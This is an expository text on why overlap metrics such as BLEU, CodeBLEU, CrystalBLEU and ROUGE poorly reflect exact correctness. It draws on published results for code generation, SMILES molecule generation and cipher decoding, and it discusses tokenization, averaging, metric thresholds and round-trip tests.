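Eghbali and Pradel's remedy, CrystalBLEU, counts every n-gram of one to four tokens in a large sample of code, lists the k most frequent (k = 500 in its standard example), and calculates BLEU without them. According to *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, this removes the listed n-grams from the numerator and denominator of each precision and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. The method needs no parser and works for any programming language.

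To test CrystalBLEU, Eghbali and Pradel used two existing datasets and a new one of programs known to be equivalent. They measured distinguishability, the average score of pairs that do the same thing divided by the average score of pairs that don't. They report that CrystalBLEU separates similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as effectively as BLEU and CodeBLEU. In *CodeBERTScore*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurement on solutions to competition problems. For Java they got 2.36 for BLEU, 1.44 for CodeBLEU and 5.96 for CrystalBLEU, so CrystalBLEU does improve on the other two by this measure.

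However, the measure has two weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues showed that anyone can inflate it by raising the scores to a power. If equivalent pairs average 0.9 and other pairs 0.7, the ratio is about 1.3. Raising every score in those two groups to the tenth power increases the ratio to about 12, but the metric still ranks the pairs in the same order. With a large enough power, they raised the ratio for their own metric to 120,000. When they instead compared rankings with the results of running tests, CrystalBLEU did no better than BLEU in any of four programming languages. Its correlation with the test results was 0.471 in Java, compared with 0.481 for BLEU, and 0.046 in C++, compared with 0.112 for BLEU.

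The other weakness, which matters more for single errors, is that the pairs that did different things in these experiments were solutions to different problems, which rarely look alike once the common syntax is removed. Dristi and Dwyer first repeated that design in Python. Equivalent programs averaged 0.39 on CrystalBLEU and unrelated ones 0.05, and distinguishability was 8.60. They then replaced the unrelated programs with slightly altered copies that gave a different output on every test input. These wrong programs scored 0.98, and distinguishability fell to 0.40. Distinguishability also fell below 1 for CodeBLEU and two metrics based on neural networks, but CrystalBLEU had the largest drop.

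This result occurs because the filter removes the n-grams that all programs share, but a copy with one error also shares the rare ones with the reference. The filter may even hide the error. An operator such as "==" is so common in code that the filter probably removes it, in which case a wrong "==" no longer lowers the single-token precision.

The choice of k is also unsettled. According to *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of models that write driving scenarios, Eghbali and Pradel recommend 500 and found that values from 100 to 1,000 worked best for Java and C++. Dristi and Dwyer used 50 and noted that the filter often removed nearly all the overlap, leaving a score of zero. They concluded that the right value for Python needs further study. CrystalBLEU makes more sense for tasks that measure resemblance, such as detecting code plagiarism, which *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect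 Code Plagiarism?* (2026) uses it for.

### What counts as a token

All of these calculations depend on how the evaluator splits the text into tokens. The more tokens there are, the smaller the share that one error affects.

Gros and colleagues compare the reference "calls function foo()" with the candidate "uses function foo()". If the texts are split at spaces, each has three tokens, and the longest sequence they share is one bigram. If each parenthesis is a separate token, each text has five tokens, and they share three bigrams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram. This change in tokenization alone raises the score by more than 15 points in one version of BLEU and by nearly 40 in another.

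Using characters as tokens has a still larger effect. In the previous section's example, the reference was "if count % 2 != 0 :" and the wrong line had "==" instead of "!=". With code symbols as tokens, the wrong line had a BLEU score of 0.49, and the correct shorter line, "if count % 2 :", scored 0.47. With characters as tokens, including spaces, the reference has 19 tokens and only one is wrong. The wrong line's BLEU score rises to 0.85 and the correct line's to 0.67. ROUGE-L for the wrong line rises from 0.86 to 0.95.

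Many language models split rare words into more common pieces called subwords, so a name like "getMaxValue" might become "get", "Max" and "Value". Applis notes that this increases the number of tokens and so raises the BLEU score. For example, an output with one wrong token out of 20 scores 0.86. If a tokenizer splits each token in two, the score rises to 0.93 when only one piece of the wrong token is wrong, and to 0.91 when both are.

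Another kind of preprocessing hides errors completely. Older translation systems replaced rare words with a single marker for "unknown word". Post did this to both the output and the reference, as a researcher might do by accident, and the score for one English-to-Finnish system rose from 22.2 to 25.4. In code, where many names are rare, two different rare names would both be replaced by the marker and count as a match.

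Papers on gloss translation have the reporting problem that Post described. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* reviewed 14 of them and found that ten did not adequately explain how they had computed BLEU.

### When errors average out

Papineni and colleagues relied on errors in individual scores averaging out over a test corpus, and their data partly support this. They divided 500 sentences into 20 blocks of 25 and scored each block separately. The two closest machine systems averaged 0.081 and 0.090, a difference of 0.009, while each system's scores varied from block to block with a standard deviation of at least 0.020. A paired test across the 20 blocks still showed that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. This is expected if each output's score is its true quality plus a random error. The error in the average then shrinks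 with the square root of the number of outputs, so with 2,500 outputs it is a fiftieth of the error in a single score.

That reasoning requires the metric's errors to be unrelated to which system is being scored. If BLEU undervalues two systems by the same amount on average, the difference between their average scores is still right. Equal undervaluation is plausible for two versions of one system, and Callison-Burch and colleagues accept BLEU for tracking broad changes to a single system. But if BLEU favors the kind of output one system produces, that advantage is part of the average, and a larger test set only measures it more precisely.

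In an example from *Neural Program Generation Modulo Static Analysis* (2021), two models wrote programs for a file-reading task. The output of the language model CodeGPT scored 25.11, and the output of NSG, the model the paper introduces, scored 19.07. The paper judges the NSG program clearly better and attributes CodeGPT's higher score to variable names that happened to match the reference. Although the paper is judging its own model, the mechanism is easy to check, and the paper adds that the situation "arose often". A model that tends to choose common variable names gets a higher score for them in every program it writes.

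In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation systems, human judges ranked one entry first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared it with six fully automatic systems of the same type, all trained on the same data and most of them tuned to maximize BLEU. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning each preserved. When the edited entry was included, that figure fell to 14 percent.

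Averaging also can't restore a difference that the metric barely registers. Callison-Burch and colleagues advise against using BLEU to monitor improvements that occur infrequently in a test set. Suppose a developer fixes a wrong operator in one of 100 programs, each about 100 tokens long, and the program now matches its reference exactly. Exact-match accuracy rises by one percentage point, while BLEU rises by about 0.03 points out of 100.

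## Why models with different exact accuracy can score almost alike

A model's average score on an overlap metric depends on how often its outputs are exactly right and on how closely its wrong outputs resemble the references. Two models can therefore differ widely in exact accuracy and still have nearly the same average, and the less accurate one can even score higher.

### Averaging right and wrong outputs

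Let E be a model's exact-match accuracy and s the mean score of the outputs that are not exact matches. If every exact match scores 1, the model's average score is

S = E + (1 − E) × s

Suppose s, the average score of a wrong output, is 0.90, which is an ordinary BLEU score for an output with one wrong token. A model that is exactly right 60 percent of the time then averages 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.96, and a model that is right 40 percent of the time averages 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.94. The first model produces 50 percent more correct outputs, but its score is only 0.02 higher. When s is the same for both models, the difference in score is the difference in exact accuracy multiplied by 1 − s, which is 0.10 here.

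If the average score of wrong outputs, s, differs between models, the metric can rank the models in the wrong order. A model with exact accuracy E = 0.40 and s = 0.70 averages 0.82, while a model with E = 0.30 and s = 0.80 averages 0.86. The second model scores higher because its wrong outputs are closer to the references, although it is right less often.

The formula can also be written as

1 − S = (1 − E) × (1 − s)

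The left side is the gap between the model's score and a perfect score. A developer can halve this gap by halving the number of wrong outputs, or by leaving the number unchanged and making each wrong output half as far from its reference. Both improve the score equally, but only the first gives users more correct outputs.

*Out of the BLEU* describes an extreme case in which two imaginary code models both have a BLEU score of 50 out of 100. Every output of model A scores 50, while half of model B's outputs score 100 and the other half score 0. In the formula, A has E = 0 and s = 0.50, and B has E = 0.50 and s = 0. The paper argues that B may well be the better model. It illustrates a score near 50 with a real output from a task to concatenate the strings in the list ['a', 'b', 'c']. One model wrote "set(['a','b','b'])", which scored 48.09 even though it concatenates nothing and copies the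 list incorrectly.

The formula is exact for ROUGE, and for BLEU when an evaluator scores each output separately and averages the results, as long as exact matches score 1. It is only approximate for corpus BLEU, which pools the n-gram counts of all outputs. Suppose a test set has two outputs, one of 10 tokens and one of 40. A model gets one exactly right, and its other output has the right length but shares no token with the reference. Exact-match accuracy is 0.50 whichever output is correct, but corpus BLEU is 0.82 if the long one is correct and 0.18 if the short one is.

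### The effect of length

Small differences in accuracy per token become large differences in exact accuracy when outputs are long. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then an output of L tokens is entirely right with probability p^L. A model with p = 0.99 gets 37 percent of 100-token outputs entirely right, and a model with p = 0.995 gets 61 percent.

BLEU barely changes with this difference. An n-gram matches only if all n of its tokens are right, so the four precisions are about p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is p^2.5, regardless of output length. This estimate ignores accidental matches and assumes that every error replaces one token with another, so the lengths stay equal.

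| Tokens per output | Exact accuracy, p = 0.99 | Exact accuracy, p = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% |
| Corpus BLEU at any of these lengths | about 0.975 | about 0.988 |

At 500 tokens, the second model is exactly right about 12 times as often as the first, but its BLEU score is only 0.013 higher. ROUGE-L is roughly p, so the models score about 0.990 and 0.995. In the averaging formula, s, the average score of the wrong outputs, is very high for both models. For ROUGE-L at 100 tokens, it is about 0.98 for the first model and 0.99 for the second.

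Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use the same calculation and say that its independence assumption is false. One wrong token often leads to others. For example, a model that chooses the wrong function will probably get the arguments wrong too. Clustered errors spoil fewer outputs than the same number of scattered errors, so two models can also score alike but differ in exact accuracy because their errors are distributed differently.

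Suppose a model gets four out of five 100-token outputs perfectly right, and the fifth has ten wrong tokens in a row in the middle. Its token accuracy is 98 percent and its exact accuracy is 80 percent. The model above, which gets 99 percent of tokens right with its errors scattered at random, has an exact accuracy of only 37 percent. Yet their BLEU scores are almost the same, at 0.977 and 0.975 respectively. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.98 and 0.99, so the model with much lower exact accuracy gets the better score.

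### Concurrent programs

Published comparisons show similar results. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on concurrent programming, where several parts of a program, called threads, run at the same time and can interfere with each other. The test had 115 Java problems, of which 43 came from a textbook and 72 were variants. A program passed if it compiled and Java PathFinder, a tool that systematically tries the different orders in which the threads could run, found no error within fixed limits on time and depth.

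Huang and colleagues also compared each program with a reference solution using CodeBLEU, focusing on its syntax and data-flow parts. Twenty of the 23 models scored between 0.45 and 0.58, but their pass rates with one attempt per problem ranged from 2.6 to 77.4 percent.

| Model | Programs that passed | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 0.576 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.6% | 0.514 |
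| Phi-4 14B | 33.9% | 0.532 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3.5% | 0.531 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6% | 0.503 |

Phi-4 solved 39 problems and Zephyr solved four, but their scores differ by about 0.001. Nearly all of Zephyr's failures were programs that didn't compile. Llama 3.3 solved 57 problems and scored lower than both.

The averaging formula needs a small change here, because a correct program seldom copies the reference and so doesn't score 1. Let F be the share of programs that pass, a the mean score of those programs, and b the mean score of the rest. The model's average is then

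S = F × a + (1 − F) × b

If a model's correct and incorrect outputs have similar average scores, the fraction that are correct has little effect on its overall score. Huang and colleagues found that correct programs had a median CodeBLEU of 0.536, and that their scores overlapped widely with those of incorrect programs, some of which scored higher. If correct programs averaged 0.54 and incorrect ones 0.50 for every model, a model that solved all 115 problems would score only 0.04 more than one that solved none.

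CodeBLEU has some relation to correctness in these results. The four models with the highest pass rates also have the four highest CodeBLEU scores, and the correlation between pass rate and CodeBLEU is about 0.72 across all 23 models. Without those four, it drops to about 0.44. CodeBLEU could therefore identify the leading group, but it was a poor guide to the order of the rest.

The pass rates aren't perfect either. Huang and colleagues inspected 115 of the passing programs by hand and judged 106 of them correct. In some of the other nine, each thread worked on its own copy of an object, so the threads never interacted as the problem required. This 8 percent error rate is much too small to explain the difference between Phi-4 and Zephyr.

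### Molecules

Work with SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as text, gives evidence of the same problem outside programming, though one often relevant result is weaker than it looks. *IMG2SMI* (Campos and Ji, 2021) describes a model trained to convert a drawing of a molecule into its SMILES string. The paper compares the model with OSRA, an older program based on hand-written rules, and with a baseline that in effect answers with a random molecule.

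| System | BLEU-1 | ROUGE | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRA | 0.051 | 0.068 | almost none |
| Random molecule | 0.053 | 0.042 | none |
| IMG2SMI | 0.062 | 0.624 | 7.2% |

Campos and Ji concluded that BLEU is "virtually unchanged across systems", and the random baseline does score slightly higher than OSRA. (A fourth system, DECIMER, produced no successful output and scored 0 on every overlap metric.) BLEU did not reflect a large improvement in resemblance that ROUGE and several measures of chemical similarity detected. But exact match was low throughout, so the table doesn't show BLEU missing a large difference in exact accuracy.

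The BLEU figures are also hard to explain. If exact matches score 1, the average BLEU score can't be lower than exact-match accuracy, yet IMG2SMI has a BLEU-1 of 0.062 and an exact-match accuracy of 0.072. One possible reason is that Campos and Ji converted molecules to a standard spelling before testing for an exact match but not before computing BLEU. They attribute the gap between ROUGE and BLEU to extra tokens in the model's output, but its outputs averaged 47.7 characters and the references 43.9. With lengths so similar, a recall of 0.624 implies a precision of roughly 0.57, far above 0.062. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about BLEU.

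Better evidence comes from models that write a SMILES string from an English description. In *MolGVR*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected results on ChEBI-20, a widely used dataset for this task, and converted the strings to a standard spelling before scoring them. Several pairs of models have similar BLEU scores but very different exact-match accuracy. In other pairs, the model with the higher BLEU score has the lower exact-match accuracy.

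| Model | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| MolReGPT | 0.860 | 28.0% |
| Chem-R with additional training | 0.861 | 58.3% |
| BioT5 | 0.867 | 41.3% |
| BioT5+ | 0.872 | 52.2% |
| ChemDFM-v1.5 | 0.903 | 53.0% |
| MolGVR | 0.886 | 58.2% |
| T5-base | 0.765 | 6.9% |
| ether0 | 0.390 | 27.0% |
| MolT5-base | 0.769 | 8.1% |
| MolT5-large | 0.854 | 31.1% |

MolReGPT and the retrained Chem-R differ by only 0.001 in BLEU, but Chem-R produces the correct molecule twice as often. BioT5+ has an exact accuracy 11 percentage points higher than BioT5 on the test set, but its BLEU score is only 0.005 higher.

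ChemDFM has the highest BLEU score of any model but fewer exact matches than MolGVR. Tan and colleagues, who developed MolGVR, explain that BLEU is sensitive to small variations in the string even when two molecules are very similar. Consistent with this, the averaging formula puts the mean score of wrong outputs at about 0.79 for ChemDFM and 0.73 for MolGVR, which suggests that ChemDFM's mistakes are closer to the references. These estimates are rough because corpus BLEU doesn't follow the formula exactly.

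The reversal between T5-base and ether0 is much larger and probably has a different cause. On average, ether0's outputs are 861 single-character edits away from the reference, compared with 25 for T5-base. A few extremely long outputs would produce such an average and would also lower corpus BLEU, which gives long outputs more weight than exact-match accuracy does.

BLEU and exact match rank other pairs of models in the same order. For example, MolT5-large clearly beats the smaller MolT5-base on both measures. Tan and colleagues list both measures for 18 models on ChEBI-20, including their own. Of the 153 possible pairs, BLEU and exact match put 125 in the same order and 27 in opposite orders, and one pair ties on BLEU. BLEU is thus a fair guide to whether a model is in the strong or the weak half of the list, but choosing between two strong models requires their exact-match scores.

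Changes to a single system show the problem even more clearly. MolGVR has a verifier, which checks a molecule against the requirements in the description, and a refiner, which rewrites the molecules that fail. Tan and colleagues added both to Chem-R and tested it on a second dataset, PCDes. BLEU rose from 0.649 to 0.703, but exact match rose only from 41.1 to 41.4 percent. When they instead trained Chem-R further, BLEU rose by a similar amount, to 0.717, but exact match rose to 50.2 percent. The verifier and refiner mostly improved wrong answers without making them correct. For instance, more of the strings were valid molecules, but few more were the right molecule.

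In another test on ChEBI-20, Tan and colleagues applied the refiner to every output of their own model, including the correct ones. Exact match fell from 57.1 to 21.8 percent because the refiner changed many molecules that had been right. BLEU fell only from 0.877 to 0.822, which a developer looking at BLEU alone might consider a modest loss, even though the system had lost more than half of its correct answers.

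The original *Chem-R* paper (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured exact match when the model had to write a molecule and BLEU when it had to describe one in English.

### How large a difference in score has to be

In 2022, *Out of the BLEU* tested whether a large enough difference between two models' overlap scores is reliable for code, by comparing metrics with programmers' ratings. The programmers rated each output from 0, for code irrelevant to the problem, to 4, for code that solves it. The ratings therefore measure usefulness rather than exact correctness, though only a working solution gets a 4.

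The main dataset was CoNaLa, which consists of programming questions with short Python answers, usually one line long. Sixteen programmers rated the outputs of five models on 472 tasks. OpenAI's Codex and a version of TranX, an older and smaller model, had almost identical BLEU scores of 33.04 and 33.14. Their ratings from the programmers, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, were 59.9 for Codex and 40.1 for TranX. Codex did score higher on ROUGE-L, by 56.5 to 52.8, and on CodeBLEU, by 46.6 to 34.3.

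Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so the researchers also built synthetic models. To make each one, they replaced 1 to 30 percent of a model's outputs with outputs for the same tasks that the programmers had rated higher or lower. This gave them 81 models, real and synthetic. For each pair, they tested whether the differences in score and in ratings were statistically significant, and whether the two agreed.

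| Difference in BLEU (0–100 scale) | Pairs of models | BLEU and ratings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | 427 | 85.5% |
| Significant, below 2 points | 187 | 2.7% |
| Significant, 2 to 5 points | 747 | 15.1% |
| Significant, 5 to 10 points | 890 | 12.0% |
| Significant, 10 points or more | 1,070 | 0.6% |

The first row contains the pairs of models that BLEU could not tell apart. The programmers' ratings differed significantly in 85.5 percent of those pairs. That figure probably overstates how often this would happen with real models, because the researchers built the synthetic ones to differ in their ratings. Even so, a tie on BLEU is very weak evidence that two models are equally good.

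The paper recommends treating any difference of less than five points on CoNaLa as unreliable, whichever metric is used. For BLEU, even a five-point difference isn't enough. BLEU scores conflicted with the ratings in 12 percent of pairs that were five to ten points apart, and the error rate fell below 5 percent only for differences of ten points or more. ROUGE-L did better, conflicting with the ratings in 3.7 percent of pairs five to ten points apart and in none above ten.

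On the second dataset, the Hearthstone cards that Ling and colleagues introduced, the recommended minimum difference is two points. The results again support this for ROUGE-L, which never disagreed with the ratings at or above that difference. But BLEU disagreed in 24 percent of pairs two to four points apart and in 27 percent of those further apart. This dataset is a weak basis for a general rule because it has only 66 test cards and all 29 models derive from two original ones. The safe threshold evidently depends on the metric and the dataset, so a rule from one benchmark can't simply be applied to another.

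### The case for smooth scores

Exact match can also mislead by making steady progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) popularized the idea that some abilities are absent in smaller language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. If per-token accuracy p rises smoothly as models grow, exact-match accuracy on an L-token answer, roughly p^L, can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply.

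They tested this on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models had to multiply two 2-digit numbers and add two 4-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact accuracy rose abruptly with model size. The same outputs improved steadily when scored by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to get the reference answer. With a larger test set, the smallest models did better than chance even by exact accuracy.

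The formulas for independent errors show why a developer might want both kinds of measure.

| Accuracy per token | Corpus BLEU | Exact accuracy at 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.975 | 37% |
| 0.995 | 0.988 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 90% |

Early in training, a model that improves from 0.90 to 0.95 per-token accuracy has halved its errors. BLEU rises by 0.11, but the expected number of exact matches on a test set of 200 outputs goes from practically zero to about one, which is too few to measure. Exact match becomes more informative later. When per-token accuracy improves from 0.99 to 0.999, BLEU rises by only 0.02, while exact accuracy rises from 37 to 90 percent.

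This is a good argument for tracking training with a smooth score, but BLEU isn't an especially smooth one. Schaeffer and colleagues classify both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum (the version of ROUGE-L for texts of several lines) as "sharp" metrics, because in their simulations both fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 percent. BLEU varies as p^2.5, so it is as sharp as exact accuracy would be for an output of two and a half tokens. Accuracy per token, token edit distance and the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer are all smoother.

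The choice of metric also doesn't explain every sudden improvement. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already checked three text-generation tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and other metrics that give partial credit, and the jump appeared with all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also found a jump on two multiple-choice exams when it measured the probability of the correct answer. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the metric accounts for some but not all of the reported cases. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported jumps were artifacts.

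Smooth scores can sometimes help to predict exact ones. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) scored 56 models on multiple-choice questions by the probability each model gave to the correct option. Accuracy was almost linear in this score, so Wu and Lo could fit the relation on weaker models and forecast the accuracy of stronger ones. This works because a model's choice follows directly from the probabilities it gives the options. An overlap score has no such fixed relation to exact accuracy, since many combinations of E and s give the same S.

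The argument for smooth scores also doesn't show that a model with a high score produces usable output. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to using token edit distance to measure arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 is only one edit away, but it is wrong by 7,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that people often ultimately care about the all-or-nothing measure, because it determines whether a model is useful in practice, and that it is unclear whether a smooth measure can predict it. In the table above, a model that improves from a BLEU score of 0.77 to 0.88 has made real progress, but more than 99 percent of its outputs still contain an error.

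## Encodings, ciphers and identifiers, where only one string is correct

When a task asks for encoded data, a decoded message, a serial number or a passport number, its rules allow only one correct string, so exact match can't reject a correct answer for being written differently. An evaluator still has to decide which characters belong to the answer and which differences to ignore, and a bad decision can make exact match as misleading as BLEU.

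### One wrong character in Base64

In Base64, "Hello world" is SGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=, where the final "=" pads the last group to four characters. If a model writes E instead of Q, the result is still valid Base64, but it decodes to "Hello worla".

With characters as tokens, the wrong string matches the reference on 15 of 16 single characters, 13 of 15 bigrams, 12 of 14 3-grams and 11 of 13 4-grams. The product of these four fractions is 0.589, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 0.88. ROUGE-L is 15/16, or 0.94. Both scores are high even though the wrong string would be rejected if the encoded text were a password.

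Splitting at spaces instead makes the whole string one token. A string with any error then doesn't match, so BLEU and ROUGE are both 0, the same as for a random string. ROUGE-1 can only be 0 or 1, which makes it equivalent to exact match. BLEU has a further problem because even the correct string contains no bigrams, so its bigram precision is 0/0, which a program has to handle as a special case.

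Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that widely used code for BLEU and ROUGE-2 returns 0 whenever the answer or the reference is shorter than the metric's longest n-gram, which is four tokens for BLEU and two for ROUGE-2. The answer "Paris" therefore scores 0 on both metrics even when the reference is also "Paris". In the question-answering datasets they examined, most reference answers are only one or two words long.

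Researchers use these datasets to compare methods that predict when a model's answer is wrong, so a metric that marks correct answers as wrong can change which method appears best. Ielanskyi and colleagues raised one method's share of top-three places from 12.5 to 50 percent by picking whichever metric favored it.

The damage in the Base64 example is small because each character carries six bits, so one wrong character changes at most two bytes. Encrypted data can be much more fragile. AES, a standard cipher, works on blocks of 16 bytes, and in one common way of chaining the blocks, a single wrong bit garbles a whole block of the decrypted text and alters the next. Many current systems also attach a code that reveals any change, and the receiver rejects the entire message if it detects one. In a compressed file, the decoder can lose its place at the error and misread everything after it.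 BLEU is the same whether the error corrupts one letter or the whole file.

Even unrelated strings can also get high character-level scores when the alphabet is small. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, condenses any file into a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits. Because there are only 16 possible digits, the fingerprints of two unrelated files share about 73 percent of their characters on average, which gives a character-level ROUGE-1 of about 0.73.

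### What exact match has to specify

Exact match compares two strings after an evaluator has extracted the answer from the model's reply and applied the same normalization, N, to the answer and the reference:

exact match = 1 if N(answer) = N(reference), otherwise 0

A normalization is harmless if it never equates two strings with different meanings. Removing a space or line break from the end of a Base64 string is harmless because neither character encodes any data. Removing the final "=" is also harmless, since a program can work out the padding from the string's length.

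Ignoring capitalization can make a wrong Base64 string count as correct, because "y" and "Y" stand for different numbers in Base64. Changing the "y" in SGVsbG8gd29ybGQ= to "Y" changes the decoded text from "Hello world" to "Hello woXld". The correct string contains 12 letters, so 4,096 (2^12) strings match it after lowercasing, and only one of them is correct. Ignoring capitalization is right for hexadecimal, where "3F" and "3f" are the same number.

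The scoring rules therefore have to fit the task. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple deterministic tasks and listed their rules for each. For ciphers, they ignored only quotation marks around the answer. For acronyms, they also ignored spaces and capitalization. For arithmetic, they accepted large numbers with or without commas. For birthdays, they converted the answer into a date and required the correct day, month and year.

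A published accuracy also needs a statement of its uncertainty. If a model gets a share p of n independent outputs right, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

GPT-4 decoded 51 of 100 ordinary sentences in one of McCoy and colleagues' tests, so the standard error is 5 percentage points. The error bars in their charts extend one standard error on each side. A 95 percent confidence interval is about twice as wide, from 41 to 61 percent.

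The standard error formula is unreliable when the measured accuracy is zero, because it gives a standard error of zero however small the test. In a later experiment, GPT-4o correctly encoded none of 25 texts with a shift of six letters. A model with a true accuracy of 11 percent would fail on all 25 about one time in twenty, so the result only shows that GPT-4o's accuracy is probably below 11 percent.

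### Round-trip tests

An evaluator can avoid most of these decisions with a round-trip test, decoding the candidate with a standard program and comparing the result with the original data. This measures whether the recipient would get the right data, and the evaluator doesn't have to normalize the encoded string.

| Candidate | Decodes to | Character BLEU | Exact match | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
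| SGVsbG8gd29ybGQ= | Hello world | 1 | 1 | passes |
| SGVsbG8gd29ybGE= | Hello worla | 0.88 | 0 | fails |
| SGVsbG8gd29YbGQ= | Hello woXld | 0.82 | 0 | fails |
| SGVsbG8gd29ybGR= | Hello world | 0.88 | 0 | passes with a lenient decoder |

The last string differs from the correct one only in the spare bits that Josefsson's standard requires encoders to set to zero. A lenient decoder recovers the right text from it, so it fails exact match but passes the round trip. Its BLEU score is the same as that of the string that decodes to "Hello worla". The string is wrong if the task is to follow the standard, though it may be good enough for transmitting the text.

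The result also depends on the decoder. Python's standard Base64 decoder skips characters outside the Base64 alphabet by default, so a string with a stray asterisk in the middle would pass. A stricter test decodes the candidate, re-encodes the result and checks that it matches the candidate exactly. The decoder should be ordinary software and not the model under test, because the model could make the same mistake in both directions and the test would miss it.

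To score a decoding task, the evaluator encodes the model's answer and compares the result with the input. This round-trip test needs no reference answer and also handles ambiguous inputs. Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "-ay", so "identstray" could come from "tridents" or "strident". McCoy and colleagues accepted either one, as a round-trip test would.

### Cipher experiments

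Ciphers are useful for comparing exact accuracy with partial credit because the correct answer is known and the outputs are long enough to be nearly right. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Rot-13, which shifts letters by 13 places, is common on internet forums.

In 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 was 51 percent when the correct answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable jumble of words. To examine the errors, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to an unlikely word with a similar spelling. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". In more than half of these tests, it produced the likely word instead of the correct one.

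Only one of the 44 characters in that sentence is wrong, and its word-level BLEU is 0.78 when the question mark is a separate token. Partial credit is especially unhelpful here because the wrong sentence makes more sense than the right one, so a reader without the reference would have no reason to suspect it.

Edit distance, counted here in characters, distinguishes near misses from unrelated outputs, whereas exact match scores both as 0. GPT-4's rot-13 outputs were 3.4 edits from the reference on average. For rot-10, a rare cipher on which its accuracy was below 3 percent, the average was 68.4, and some outputs were famous quotations unrelated to the input.

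Edit distance also gave the researchers more statistical power. They tested whether GPT-3.5 encoded probable sentences better than improbable ones. Exact accuracy was close to zero throughout, and the effect on it was not significant (p = 0.61), but the effect on edit distance was (p < 0.01).

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *CipherBank*. They encrypted 262 short texts, such as passport details and payment records, with nine ciphers. They gave each model three solved examples of a cipher, then asked it to decode a new text. The main measure was exact match on every character. The second was Levenshtein similarity, which is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text.

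Averaged over all nine ciphers, the two measures put 110 of the 120 possible pairs of models in the same order and have the same top three. On single ciphers, they can disagree badly. The last column below is calculated from the averaging formula in the previous section, which is exact for this kind of score.

| Cipher | Model | Exact match | Similarity | Similarity of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
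| Rot-13 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.2% | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| Rot-13 | o1 | 59.9% | 0.832 | 0.58 |
| Rot-13 | o1-mini | 46.2% | 0.976 | 0.95 |
| SwapPairs | o1 | 32.1% | 0.921 | 0.88 |
| SwapPairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.926 | 0.92 |

On rot-13, OpenAI's o1 solved more texts than o1-mini, by about three standard errors, but its outputs were much less similar to the correct texts. Seven less accurate models scored higher than o1 on similarity. The wrong answers from o1 tended to be completely wrong, while those from o1-mini were nearly right. On SwapPairs, a cipher that exchanges neighboring characters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than o1 on similarity but solved about a fifth as many texts.

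Here too, a model can get a similarity score above zero without decoding anything. The main rot-13 test changes only the letters, so digits, spaces and punctuation are already correct in the input. One text is an 84-character sentence that gives a man's first name, date of birth and passport number. Copying the encrypted version would get 32 of the 84 characters right, for a similarity of at least 0.38. Mixtral-8x22B had an average similarity of 0.45 on rot-13 but solved 0.4 percent of the texts.

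The errors also tend to occur in the parts of the text that matter most. Li and colleagues found that models often got names wrong and guessed words from context instead of applying the cipher to each letter, which doesn't work for a passport number. When the researchers encrypted the digits as well as the letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy over five ciphers fell from 64.5 to 25.4 percent, and GPT-4o's fell from 8.6 percent to zero. A decoded text with one wrong digit in the passport number still has a similarity of about 0.99.

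A third experiment shows the same reversal within a single model. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked models to encode and decode English words and random nonsense words with shift ciphers. They reported exact accuracy and character error rate (edit distance divided by reference length, where lower is better).

| GPT-4o, shift of 6 | Exact match | Character error rate |
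|---|---|---|
| English words, free-form reply | 40% | 0.217 |
| Random words, free-form reply | 20% | 0.256 |
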